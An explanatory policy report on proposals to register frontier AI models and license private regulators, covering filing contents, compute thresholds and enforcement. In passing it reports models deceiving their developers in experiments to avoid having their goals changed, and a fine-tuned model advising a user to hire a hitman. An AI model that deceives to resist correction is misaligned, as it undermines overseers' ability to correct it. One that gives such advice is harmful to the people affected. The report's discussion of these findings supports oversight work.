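# Registering frontier AI models and licensing private regulators: designs, precedents and objections

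## What do the two proposals ask for, and what problem are they meant to solve?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Private companies build most of these models, and governments have struggled to decide how to oversee them. Two proposals focus more on how oversight should work than on what the rules should say. One would require developers to register their frontier models with the government. The other would create a regulatory market, in which the government sets the results it wants, licenses private firms to work out the detailed requirements, and makes developers hire one of those firms. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, helped devise both.

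### One model release under different rules

Suppose a company called Tarn has trained a language model and wants to sell access to it next month. Training took about 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, counted as floating-point operations, or FLOP. This total, called training compute, is a rough proxy for capability, but lawmakers can use it to set a specific threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" above 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which the Trump administration rescinded in January 2025, required developers to notify the government above 10^26 FLOP. Tarn's model exceeds both thresholds, regardless of its actual capabilities.

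Under registration, Tarn would have to send a government office specified information about the model, such as its size, its training data and the tests Tarn had run. The office could penalise a false or incomplete filing, but it would not decide whether the model was safe enough to sell. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, distinguish registration from public disclosure because registration mainly informs the government, which may keep the filing confidential.

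Under licensing, Tarn would have to apply to an agency, show that it met the criteria, and wait for approval before releasing a model. To keep the licence, it might have to follow further rules for as long as the model stayed on sale.

In an audit, an outside body checks Tarn or its model against a stated standard and reports what it finds. Certification is the formal statement that Tarn or the model meets the standard. An outside body may issue it, but the EU AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems certify themselves.

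A private regulator would do more than an auditor, because it would also write the detailed requirements. It would be a licensed firm that Tarn pays and could replace with a competitor. Government would set only the outcome, for instance that the model must not raise the risk of a terrorist group building a biological weapon above the risk from existing tools. The private regulator would have to design tests for that outcome, run them on Tarn's model, and act if the model failed.

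In practice, US regulators do not keep registration and licensing clearly apart, as Guha and colleagues point out. Makers of medical devices, for example, register with the Food and Drug Administration, but riskier devices can also need approval before sale. The proposed AI register would also blur the distinction. Using unregistered models would be illegal, and Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes suspension of a registration as an "off-switch" that could quickly halt a model's deployment. Tarn would need nobody's permission to start selling, but the government could make it stop. That is fairly close to a licence that every honest applicant gets automatically and can later lose.

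### What governments cannot see

In July 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued for a register in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* because policymakers knew only what AI companies had chosen to disclose about their models. The companies themselves could only guess what safety tests their rivals were running. Outsiders could not say with confidence who was building the next, more powerful model, or who would get access to it.

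Regulators of other products, such as cars and medical devices, can buy one, take it apart and test it, and they can use published science to predict how a change in design will affect it. Patents force inventors to explain how a technology works. Hadfield argues that most of these methods don't work for frontier models. Companies treat their methods of building them as trade secrets, and few academic laboratories could afford to reproduce one. A model's software comes from training, so there are no human-written rules to read when something goes wrong. She cites an experiment in which researchers trained a publicly available model further on examples of insecure computer code. The model wrote insecure code, but it also advised a user unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. The researchers had not trained it to give such advice, and no one could fully explain why it did.

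Officials therefore have little evidence to judge by when experts disagree. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on machine learning. Bengio and Hinton think AI threatens human survival, while LeCun thinks that fear is ridiculous. Hadfield asks which experts governments are supposed to believe.

She calls the missing quality "legibility", a term from the political scientist James Scott. In Scott's history, rulers imposed surnames and drew up land maps because they could not tax people and fields they could not identify. A register would make frontier models legible in the same sense. The threshold for registering therefore marks where the government's knowledge ends, and nobody has to agree beforehand on where the danger begins. This is the idea's most attractive feature, because a government could adopt it without siding with either Hinton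 or LeCun.

It is less certain how much officials would learn from a filing. Guha and colleagues accept that governments lack reliable information about AI, but they note that some of a developer's claims can only be checked by in-depth audits, which the registering office may lack the authority and staff to perform. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a shorter policy brief by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), puts more weight on reports of harmful incidents, with light registration as a complement so that regulators can tell which other models might share a fault. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, co-wrote both of these critical works as well as the call for a register. The two sides largely agree that governments know too little, but they disagree over what registration can achieve by itself.

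### The technical deficit

Even if the government learned everything Tarn knows, it would still have to tell Tarn what to do. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments cannot yet do this. They call the gap a technical deficit, meaning that developers aren't told in enough detail how their systems must perform.

Their point of comparison is Canada's rule for soft toys. An inspector holds a sample of the toy's outer fabric at 45 degrees to a flame. The toy fails if the fabric ignites within one second and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. A manufacturer can use that rule to determine whether its toy passes. Tarn has no comparable test for whether its model is "robust" or "fair". Statisticians have several measures of fairness, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. The EU AI Act and the voluntary framework of the US standards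 agency, NIST, ask developers to identify and reduce risks, but don't specify how to measure a risk or how much of it is acceptable. The 2023 executive order required developers to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but didn't specify which tests to run.

Part of the problem is that governments struggle to recruit AI experts. Guha and colleagues reported in their brief that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States were choosing government jobs. Hadfield thinks recruitment is the smaller part of the problem. More officials would help, but they would have no settled method for testing frontier models. Drug regulators inherit an established science for deciding which risks to look for and how to run a trial, whereas methods for testing frontier models are still largely improvised and change with each generation of models.

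A Chinese standard for generative AI complicates the claim that governments can't write detailed rules. According to Hadfield and Clark, it requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. That is as precise as the toy rule, but they say nobody knows how the standard will affect the quality and cost of the systems. A government can always pick a number, so the deficit is perhaps better understood as a shortage of numbers that anyone has reason to trust.

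*Position* (2024), a paper on technical research and talent in AI governance, likewise warns that gaps in tools and expertise could weaken regulation or make it backfire. As a remedy, it calls for targeted research and more technical expertise inside governing institutions. Hadfield and Clark, by contrast, doubt that the public sector will develop the necessary technology, so they want private investors to pay for much of it.

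### The democratic deficit

Governments that cannot write technical rules usually ask industry to write them. The EU AI Act relies on private standard-setting bodies for much of its detail, and the United States and Britain have encouraged companies to follow standards from such bodies voluntarily. Hadfield and Clark object that this creates a democratic deficit, because it gives political choices to people voters cannot remove.

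They do not object to private standards as such. Nineteenth-century engineers agreed on standards for screw threads and steel rails without involving the public. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for the steam boilers that had been exploding on riverboats. Everyone wanted boilers that did not explode, so the only open questions were about engineering. Discrimination is different because elsewhere in the economy judges, juries and specialised regulators decide what counts as unlawful. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published a technical report that offers statistical measures of bias in AI systems, and a committee that picks a measure makes part of that decision for them.

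Most of the experts on ISO's technical committees work for companies that will adopt the standards. ISO also sells its standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards available in summer 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts. (A European court ruling of March 2024 may force free publication of standards that EU law relies on.) The standards also do not necessarily fill the technical gap. Under ISO's main standard for managing AI, a company sets objectives such as fairness and then documents its progress towards them, so Tarn would still be choosing its own target.

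The argument is stronger for some harms than for others. Almost nobody wants a chatbot that helps terrorists make a pathogen, just as almost nobody wants a boiler to explode. But even when people agree on the goal, someone must decide how much remaining risk to tolerate, and how many legitimate questions from biologists the model may refuse in order to reduce it. These are trade-offs between public goods, and at present the developer mostly makes them.

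A regulatory market is meant to fix both deficits by dividing the work between government and private regulators. Government would decide what outcome is required, because that is a political choice, and competing private regulators would invest in working out how to measure and achieve it.

### Where the ideas came from

The regulatory market is the older of the two proposals. Hadfield set out a general version in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*, and in December 2019 she and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, circulated a paper applying it to AI. That paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield 2020), called for regulation that was as smart as the systems it governed, was not dictated by industry alone, and could work across borders. It hardly mentioned language models, and its worked example was a commercial drone whose AI an attacker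 tries to fool. Their 2026 article applied the proposal to frontier systems and added a worked case on tests for biological weapons risk.

The register was a response to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Hadfield, Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a threshold slightly above GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, so that the duty to register would apply to the models that came next. The following year, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) developed their short commentary into a full design, and Hadfield was again an author. The papers supporting the two ideas are therefore less independent of one another than their number suggests. Some of their authors also have ties to the industry. Clark's are obvious, and Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018.

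### Apart and together

Neither proposal depends on the other. McKernon and colleagues want government to run the register itself, with little outsourcing, and they rule out licensing requirements and mandatory standards, so a country could adopt their design without ever licensing a private regulator. The regulatory market was proposed more than three years before the register, and it could cover drones, banks or hiring software, where a list of frontier models would be of little use.

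The vocabulary in recent law can be misleading. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two acts that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems. The other requires a state agency to set up an "AI Auditor Registry" by January 2029. This registry will list auditors and does not require Tarn to register a model.

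Hadfield's 2026 paper calls both proposals "legal infrastructure", meaning the institutions and processes that produce and apply rules, rather than the rules themselves. She presents them alongside a separate scheme for identifying autonomous AI agents, but does not draft a combined statute. Following Tarn through a country that had adopted both proposals can show how they would connect.

When Tarn registers its model, the government learns that the model exists, who is responsible for it and what Tarn believes it can do. Tarn's business customers check the registration before they buy. The law also requires Tarn to hire a licensed private regulator, which tests the model against the outcomes the government has set. A rival's filing might then reveal a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to look for in other models. The registry could suspend registrations while officials decide what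 level of risk to allow, and the private regulators could compete to develop a test for that ability.

With only the register, the government would learn of the new danger but have no test to impose. With only the market, it would have to set outcomes and judge whether private regulators were meeting them without independent knowledge of frontier models. Much of its information would come from the firms it was supposed to supervise. Hadfield's partial answer is that there would be fewer private regulators than AI companies, the government could demand data from the regulators as a condition of their licences, and each regulator would have reason to expose a competitor that misled officials.

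Both schemes depend on a public office that understands the technology, and governments are short of that expertise. Hadfield concedes that overseeing private regulators would take technical skill, though of a different kind, or perhaps a different amount, than regulating developers directly. She hopes the registry's staff would gain this expertise by reading filings from every developer in the market, and would become the "seed crystal" of whatever agencies prove necessary. This is a reason to build the registry first, although she does not say that the market in private regulators must wait for it.

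## What would a register of frontier models record, and how would it be used?

In their short 2023 commentary calling for a register, Hadfield and colleagues proposed a simple system, run at first by a secure office inside an existing US department. Their candidates were Commerce, which handles export controls; Energy, which monitors AI safety; and Homeland Security, which is responsible for critical infrastructure. They thought existing laws on exports and sensitive information might allow some progress before Congress passed a new law.

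Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. They would keep the model and data files, so a hacker who broke into the registry could steal the descriptions but not the model. A developer that filed an inadequate or deceptive description would, at a minimum, lose its registration. That would be a serious penalty because no one, including individuals and government bodies, could legally deploy or use an unregistered model.

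The register was also expected to expose bad actors. Most harmless companies would comply, so a developer that did not register would deserve a closer look from law enforcement. But officials would first have to learn about the unregistered model from another source.

The commentary did not specify when to file, how often to update an entry, or when a changed model counts as a new one. The 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues specifies all three and replaces the four descriptions with a form with eleven headings.

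### What developers would file

Under this design, developers would report only information that the government has a stated use for, most of which they already know. They would first give the company's legal name, registration number, address and emergency contact, plus the name of each model version and whether it is on the market or recalled. Officials could use this to reach the responsible people quickly after an incident and to know whom to take to court.

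Three headings cover a model's size, training compute and training data. Size means the number of parameters, which are the values set during training. Developers would report both the total and the average number active during use, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one input. They would count data in tokens, which for text are roughly words or pieces of words. The total parameter count and the compute figure would have to be accurate to within 10 percent, and the token count to within 5 percent. Capability tends to rise with all three, so officials could use them to forecast progress and to sort models into classes for later rules. Officials could also partly check the figures against one another. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and a developer whose filing was far from that ratio would need to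 explain why.

Developers would choose the type of data from a list that includes text, labelled images of people, genetic data and data on the toxicity of chemicals. A biosecurity agency could use the answers to decide which models to examine first. The design's summary lists "provenance" among the contents, but the detailed recommendation leaves out the data's sources and copyright status because the authors expected developers to resist. Without the sources, the entry would be of little help to an official investigating copyright or privacy. Hadfield asks for them again in her 2026 version.

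Architecture, the internal design of the model, is harder to describe on a form. Developers would give the general type, the number and kinds of layers, and whether the model can retrieve stored information. The description should be detailed enough for an expert to tell the model from similar ones that perform differently, but not to copy it. Officials need this description to interpret the other figures, since a small model with an efficient design can outperform a larger one. McKernon and colleagues admit that regulators would struggle to verify the descriptions, which might tempt developers to keep them vague.

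Experience with other statistical models suggests they are right to worry. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) found that documentation duties for models used in high-stakes decisions deter developers from inventing results, but would miss subtler manipulation if the developer described it broadly enough. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that reporting requirements for frontier AI should probably be quite specific. But specific questions go out of date, and in the United States the White House budget office must approve any set of identical questions that an agency puts to ten or more people. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) objects that an agency licensing AI models would need new approvals whenever its safety requirements changed. The need for approval could also delay updates to a detailed registration form.

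Developers would report the safety tests they had chosen to run, with the methods, the scores and any successful attempts to get round the safeguards. If one developer found a dangerous ability, officials could see which others had looked for it. The register would not require any tests, because McKernon and colleagues thought the available ones too immature to make compulsory and feared that passing a weak one would falsely reassure the public. A developer that tested nothing would have nothing to report, but officials could at least see the blank entry. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a separate plan that Hadfield also co-wrote, warns that a duty to disclose results may discourage rigorous testing. It suggests a safe harbour, which would protect developers from legal liability arising from what they report.

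The headings on deployment cover what the model is for, who can obtain it and how the developer monitors it after release. Officials would need to know before a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw the copies. The monitoring entry would state which safety metrics the developer tracks, what readings would trigger a response and when it would alert the government. After an incident, officials could compare what the developer did with what it had promised. The two remaining headings are security, which would show how well the developer protects the model from theft, and hardware, which would indicate how quickly the developer could train a larger model.

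### One model from training run to update

Suppose that Tarn, the invented company from the previous section, plans in January to train a model called Tarn 3. Under the 2024 design, it does not have to file anything yet. If the model meets the thresholds described in the next section, Tarn must register it before the public gets access, whether by download or through an API, which lets customers' software use the model on Tarn's computers. McKernon and colleagues reasoned that an earlier filing would be less reliable, because a developer would not yet know the final compute or the test results, and that developers build many models they never release.

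They accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if it is stolen or its developer loses control of it during testing. In the long run they want governments to have visibility into development too. For now, though, a model that Tarn used only inside the company would never appear on the register, even if it was helping to build the next one. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a newer framework, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that would address part of this gap by making companies report AI's role in developing new models.

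Under Kolt and colleagues' proposal, the government would learn about Tarn 3 sooner. Reports would cover upcoming training runs, including the planned architecture, compute, data and training objectives. That could give officials months to prepare, but the entries would be partly guesses.

Training and testing end in July, and Tarn files its entry in August. A shortened version might look like this, along with who could read it under each plan.

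| Field | Tarn's entry | Readers: McKernon and colleagues | Readers: Kolt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and registration status | Tarn 3, registered | Public | Not specified |
| Emergency contact | Head of safety, 24-hour telephone | Officials | Not specified |
| Size | 4 trillion parameters, 900 billion active | Officials | Officials |
| Training compute | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at first, 0.3 × 10^26 in later training | Officials | Officials |
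| Data | 50 trillion tokens: text, images, some genetic data | Officials | Officials |
| Architecture | Transformer, 120 layers, can search stored documents | Officials | Officials |
| Hardware | 10^20 operations a second, rented from one named cloud company | Officials | Officials |
| Safety tests | Testers beat the safeguards in 3 of 200 attempts; no test of hacking skill | Officials | Officials, other developers, outside experts |
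| Security | Two people must approve any copying of the weights | Officials | Officials, other developers, outside experts |
| Access and use | API only; general assistant, also good at chemistry | Officials | Officials |
| Monitoring | Filters flag weapons questions; serious cases go to government within a day | Officials | Officials, other developers, outside experts |

An official can first check the figure for initial training. Six operations times 900 billion active parameters times 50 trillion tokens is 2.7 × 10^26, which matches. The safety entry shows that Tarn has not tested for hacking skill. Under the 2024 design, the official can ask why but cannot order a test or delay the release.

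The two plans differ in who could read the information because they have different aims. McKernon and colleagues want to inform the government, so they would keep everything confidential except whether a developer has registered a particular model. Kolt and colleagues also want developers to learn from one another's failures. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, and the version sent to rivals could omit the company's name. Some safety measures that rivals ought to copy, such as a new method for making a model follow its instructions, may also be commercial secrets.

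Officials need not all see the same information. Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own field. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that US states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. Sharing a report more widely lets more experts examine it, but also creates more places from which it can leak.

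After filing, Tarn receives a unique identifier and a digital certificate, which it can display much as a secure website displays a padlock. In October it releases a version adapted for programming, which took 2 percent more compute. The design lets Tarn group similar models in a family, so it has to report only the new version's name. It must file a full entry when a version exceeds the family's previous maximum by about 20 percent in size, compute, data or the score on a test of a dangerous ability. In February Tarn confirms, in one of its twice-yearly checks, that the entry is still accurate. In April it finishes a successor trained with 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, about 24 percent more than the October version's 3.06 × 10^26, so it must file again in full before release.

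McKernon and colleagues chose six months as a compromise between annual reports and the quarterly ones that the US Commerce Department had proposed in a September 2024 draft. They thought quarterly reports would burden developers without giving officials much more information, while annual entries would become outdated. They also expected companies to try to put every model into one family, so each member would have to meet the security and other requirements that apply to the most capable one. A version released more than two years after the first registration would need a new family, because better training methods would by then produce more capability from the same compute.

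The 20 percent rule still looks fairly easy to get round. If each version is compared only with the last, Tarn could make every release 19 percent larger and double the model's size in four steps without a full filing. The twice-yearly checks should catch some of this, because a family's entry has to describe its most capable version. Additional training is harder to catch, because it can change a model's behaviour greatly with little compute, as when OpenAI turned the text predictor GPT-3 into a conversational system. Only the rule about dangerous abilities would cover such a change, and McKernon and colleagues concede that reliable tests for such abilities did not exist when they wrote.

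Suppose, finally, that an investigator finds that Tarn 3 took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts Tarn's figure of 3.0 × 10^26 outside the permitted margin. Under the 2024 design, the penalty for non-compliance would be a daily fine or a percentage of annual turnover, rising with the seriousness and frequency of the offence. The design doesn't set the percentage, but it draws partly on the EU's data protection law, which allows up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. It gives much less detail about who would discover the error. Kolt and colleagues suggest that auditors approved by the regulator could help, and that the law should punish negligent misreporting as well as lies. For a voluntary scheme, they propose a bond that developers would pay on joining and get back in stages if they reported in good faith.

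### How much force a filing would have

The weakest kind of register records a notice, and the release goes ahead. The reporting plan of Kolt and colleagues works this way, with or without legal penalties for false reports. Its value depends almost entirely on the recipients, who according to the plan need secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and independence. If they lack the skill, they may not act on Tarn's missing hacking test until somebody uses the model to break into a hospital.

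A stronger version would make Tarn wait after filing before releasing the model, so that officials could read the entry first. Neither the 2023 commentary nor the 2024 design includes a waiting period, so under either one Tarn could file in the morning and release the model that afternoon. Kolt and colleagues ask whether reports should be due a set number of days or weeks before release, but leave the question open.

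The closest existing scheme is a US executive order of June 2026. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), it invites developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but does not let the government approve or block a launch. According to Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026), it was still unclear in late July how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. A compulsory 30-day wait would give officials time to warn likely victims or persuade the developer to fix a fault. But if officials had no power to object, a determined developer could wait out the 30 days and release the model unchanged.

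The strongest version of the register forbids the use of unregistered models, and Hadfield has supported it in all three of her papers on the subject. The papers differ on who the ban should cover. The 2023 commentary applies it to everyone who uses a model's services. McKernon and colleagues also cover individuals, with smaller fines, but they consider prosecuting ordinary users a waste of public money and would concentrate on businesses, such as phone makers and search engines that build a model into their products. Hadfield's 2026 paper applies the ban to commercial buyers, who would check that a model is registered much as employers check that a new hire may legally work.

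McKernon and colleagues rely on this ban more than on fines. It costs the government little because Tarn's customers do the checking. It would also affect a foreign developer with no office in the country, because local companies could not lawfully buy from it. They suggest delaying the buyers' duty for six to twelve months after the register opens, so that companies can learn how to comply.

The ban also makes suspension powerful, and the proposed grounds for it have widened. In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues mentioned de-registration as a penalty for bad filings. By 2026 Hadfield also wanted officials to suspend a model if they detected a serious enough risk, even if its filing was honest. A customer's software might check the registration each time it called the model, so suspending Tarn 3 could stop lawful business use within minutes. A fault in the registry's computers might do the same.

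A register would be harder to enforce for open-weight models. A company that has downloaded one can run it without contacting the developer, so there is no API call at which to check its registration. Hadfield leaves open whether a business using such a model internally should have to verify its registration. Suspending the registration would make further use illegal, but officials would have to find the users one by one.

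### Registering companies, data centres or agents

A government could register developers rather than their models. New York will do so from 1 January 2027, under the statute in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Each large frontier developer must file a statement listing its names, its offices in the state, its main owners and three contacts for officials. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes or the model gets a new owner. The state will publish the list of developers and charge them for the cost of running the system.

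Tarn would file one statement in New York, however many models it sold, and the statute does not list compute, data or safety tests among the contents. The state would learn who is responsible for Tarn 3 but very little about what the model can do. The law forbids a company to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, but the specific penalty for a missing statement or uncorrected false information is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A fine of 4 percent on $500 million in revenue would be $20 million.

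Recording data centres would give officials earlier notice of a new model, since a developer needs the chips before it can train one. But McKernon and colleagues decided against recording where the machines are. A leaked list could help saboteurs and spies, and government records are not always secure. A 2015 breach at the US government's personnel office affected 22.1 million records. They would ask only for total computing capacity and the name of any cloud provider and, as a lower priority, the number and make of the chips. A few months earlier, Kolt and colleagues had included the locations of data centres among the things developers could report, but only to government. Hadfield co-wrote both papers, which suggests that even supporters of the register find this a difficult choice.

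Hadfield proposes a separate register for AI agents, which are systems that carry out plans with little supervision, for example by signing contracts or hiring people. This register would link each agent to a person or company that others can sue. Registering the model alone would not do this, because thousands of agents might run on Tarn 3, and a supplier could not learn from its registration who owned the one that had failed to pay. Hadfield would make the owners' identities public, whereas the details of models would stay confidential.

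An agent can also outlast the model it runs on, so *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes keeping an agent's legal identity and governance record separate from the model. A bank could then move its agent from Tarn 3 to a competitor's model without changing the agent's registration.

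## Which models or companies would have to register?

Every version of the register needs a rule for deciding which developers must file. Lawmakers and researchers have suggested four, based on how much computation went into training the model, how it compares with the strongest model already released, what it can do when tested, or the size of the company, regardless of the model. Ideally a register would cover the models that could do serious harm, but nobody can yet reliably identify them, so most of the rules use an indirect measure instead.

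### Counting training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, using the same rule of six operations per parameter per token that lets officials check a filing. About two of the six go into making a prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, that gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

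These dimensions are close to those of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. The result is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the threshold of 10^26 in SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

A compute threshold is practical because a company has to arrange its chips in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute its model will use, and officials could check the figure against a cloud provider's records. Compute is also closely tied to capability, at least among models built in similar ways. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research shows that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. The threshold's supporters chose that number to cover the generation of models after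 GPT-4.

California's Governor Newsom made the best-known objection to size-based thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans for models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and at least $100 million of compute to train. In his veto message, Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as those the bill covered, or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

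OpenAI's release of an early version of its o1 model the same month gave him some support. Much of o1's improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers to practice problems, and from extra time spent reasoning before it replied. A far smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. This supports covering more models, or different ones, but not leaving out the largest. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but required less of developers above it.

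### How a compute line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The compute needed would fall below even the EU's threshold after about fifteen months.

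Something like this seems to have happened already. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the company has clarified that its figure includes both pretraining, usually the largest stage, and the training that follows it.

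One commenter in that discussion guesses that Anthropic's largest models were exceptions and did exceed 10^26. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's law, because training one such model is enough. But the law requires transparency reports only for models above that threshold, as the National Law Review explains, so some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 would not need one.

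The ageing may also be getting faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for how badly its models predict unseen samples of the company's own code. Since about February 2026 the error has fallen seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. Some of that may come from larger training runs, so the figure is not a direct measure of efficiency gains.

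Critics also complain that compute thresholds cover too much. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of any given size, which is why California's legislators added the $100 million condition to SB 1047. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticized a draft federal bill written by Anthropic that would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOPs, warning that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold. On Kaplan's figures, though, most of the 2026 Claude models are at less than ten times the threshold, and some may be fairly close to it.

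Whether the registration threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the register's purpose. To watch the leading developers, officials may need to raise it as those developers spend more. To know about every model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, they would have to cut it by a factor of about six each year, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

### Comparing with the strongest released model

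Hadfield and colleagues defined their threshold relative to existing models, proposing a line just above GPT-4. McKernon and colleagues also favoured a line just above the best models at the time, because existing models had not yet caused major harm. But both proposals describe the frontier at one moment. The 2024 design turned it into fixed numbers, which go out of date like any other fixed threshold.

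A relative rule could instead raise the threshold as the most advanced models improve. The EU AI Act partly does this, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models and uses 10^25 FLOP of training compute only as a presumption that a model has them. Officials would need a common scale of capability to apply such a rule directly. One candidate is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

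A registration rule based on relative capability can pick up improvements that come from better reasoning rather than a larger pretraining run. Suppose developers had to register any model within ten points of the highest-scoring released model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses: 149 for OpenAI's o3, 142.5 for o1, 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 137 for GPT-4.5. With o3 in the lead, the rule would cover o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 was better than o1 or o3 at predicting text after pretraining.

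The weakness is that old models do not become harmless when better ones appear. Once a new leader scored 170, o3 would fall outside the rule, although it could help a criminal as much as before. Developers would also struggle to plan, because a competitor's release could change whether they had to register.

### Testing what a model can do

A test of dangerous abilities comes closest to measuring what governments want to know. It would require registration for a small model that was unusually good at designing toxins, but not for a huge one that was good only at translation. McKernon and colleagues consider such tests the ideal basis for a register, once reliable ones exist.

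Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a law should apply only after a test result. Dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Researchers also disagree about which properties matter. For example, models in some experiments have tried to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but researchers dispute whether they would do so in ordinary use. A company that must register only if it finds a dangerous ability also has a reason not to test for one.

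That incentive is especially damaging for a register, which exists to collect information. Government testers could look for dangerous capabilities instead, but they could not test every model, so they would need another rule to decide which to test first. Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider a capability trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous behaviour, provided lawmakers drafted it cautiously.

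Pretraining loss, the error in predicting text, is a simpler measurement with similar problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on it, to pace development rather than to decide who registers. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index. Companies can also change the loss figure by changing how they train or how they format the test. A limit on loss might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier. Anthropic would combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

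### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, and officials with no technical training can follow a company's spending.

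Regulators can approve medicines one product at a time, because nothing a drug company does after shipping a pill is likely to make that pill more dangerous. In banking, a failure inside the company can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so US law regulates many financial firms as firms rather than product by product. AI services seem closer to banking, because developers must keep defending them against new attacks for as long as people use them.

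Any registration form about a single model would also leave out some dangers. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's security systems. Two models might be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one could act on its own for long periods and a weaker one could provide non-public facts about biological weapons.

Covering the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. McKernon and colleagues need rules about model families and 20 percent increases because their register has an entry for each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer regularly report any major new abilities it has found, and separately report any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or risk. Under this approach, Tarn could not avoid a full filing by making each release 19 percent larger. But someone would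 have to decide what counts as "substantial", and Tarn would make that judgement first.

A company might split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators and courts already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that this would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier.

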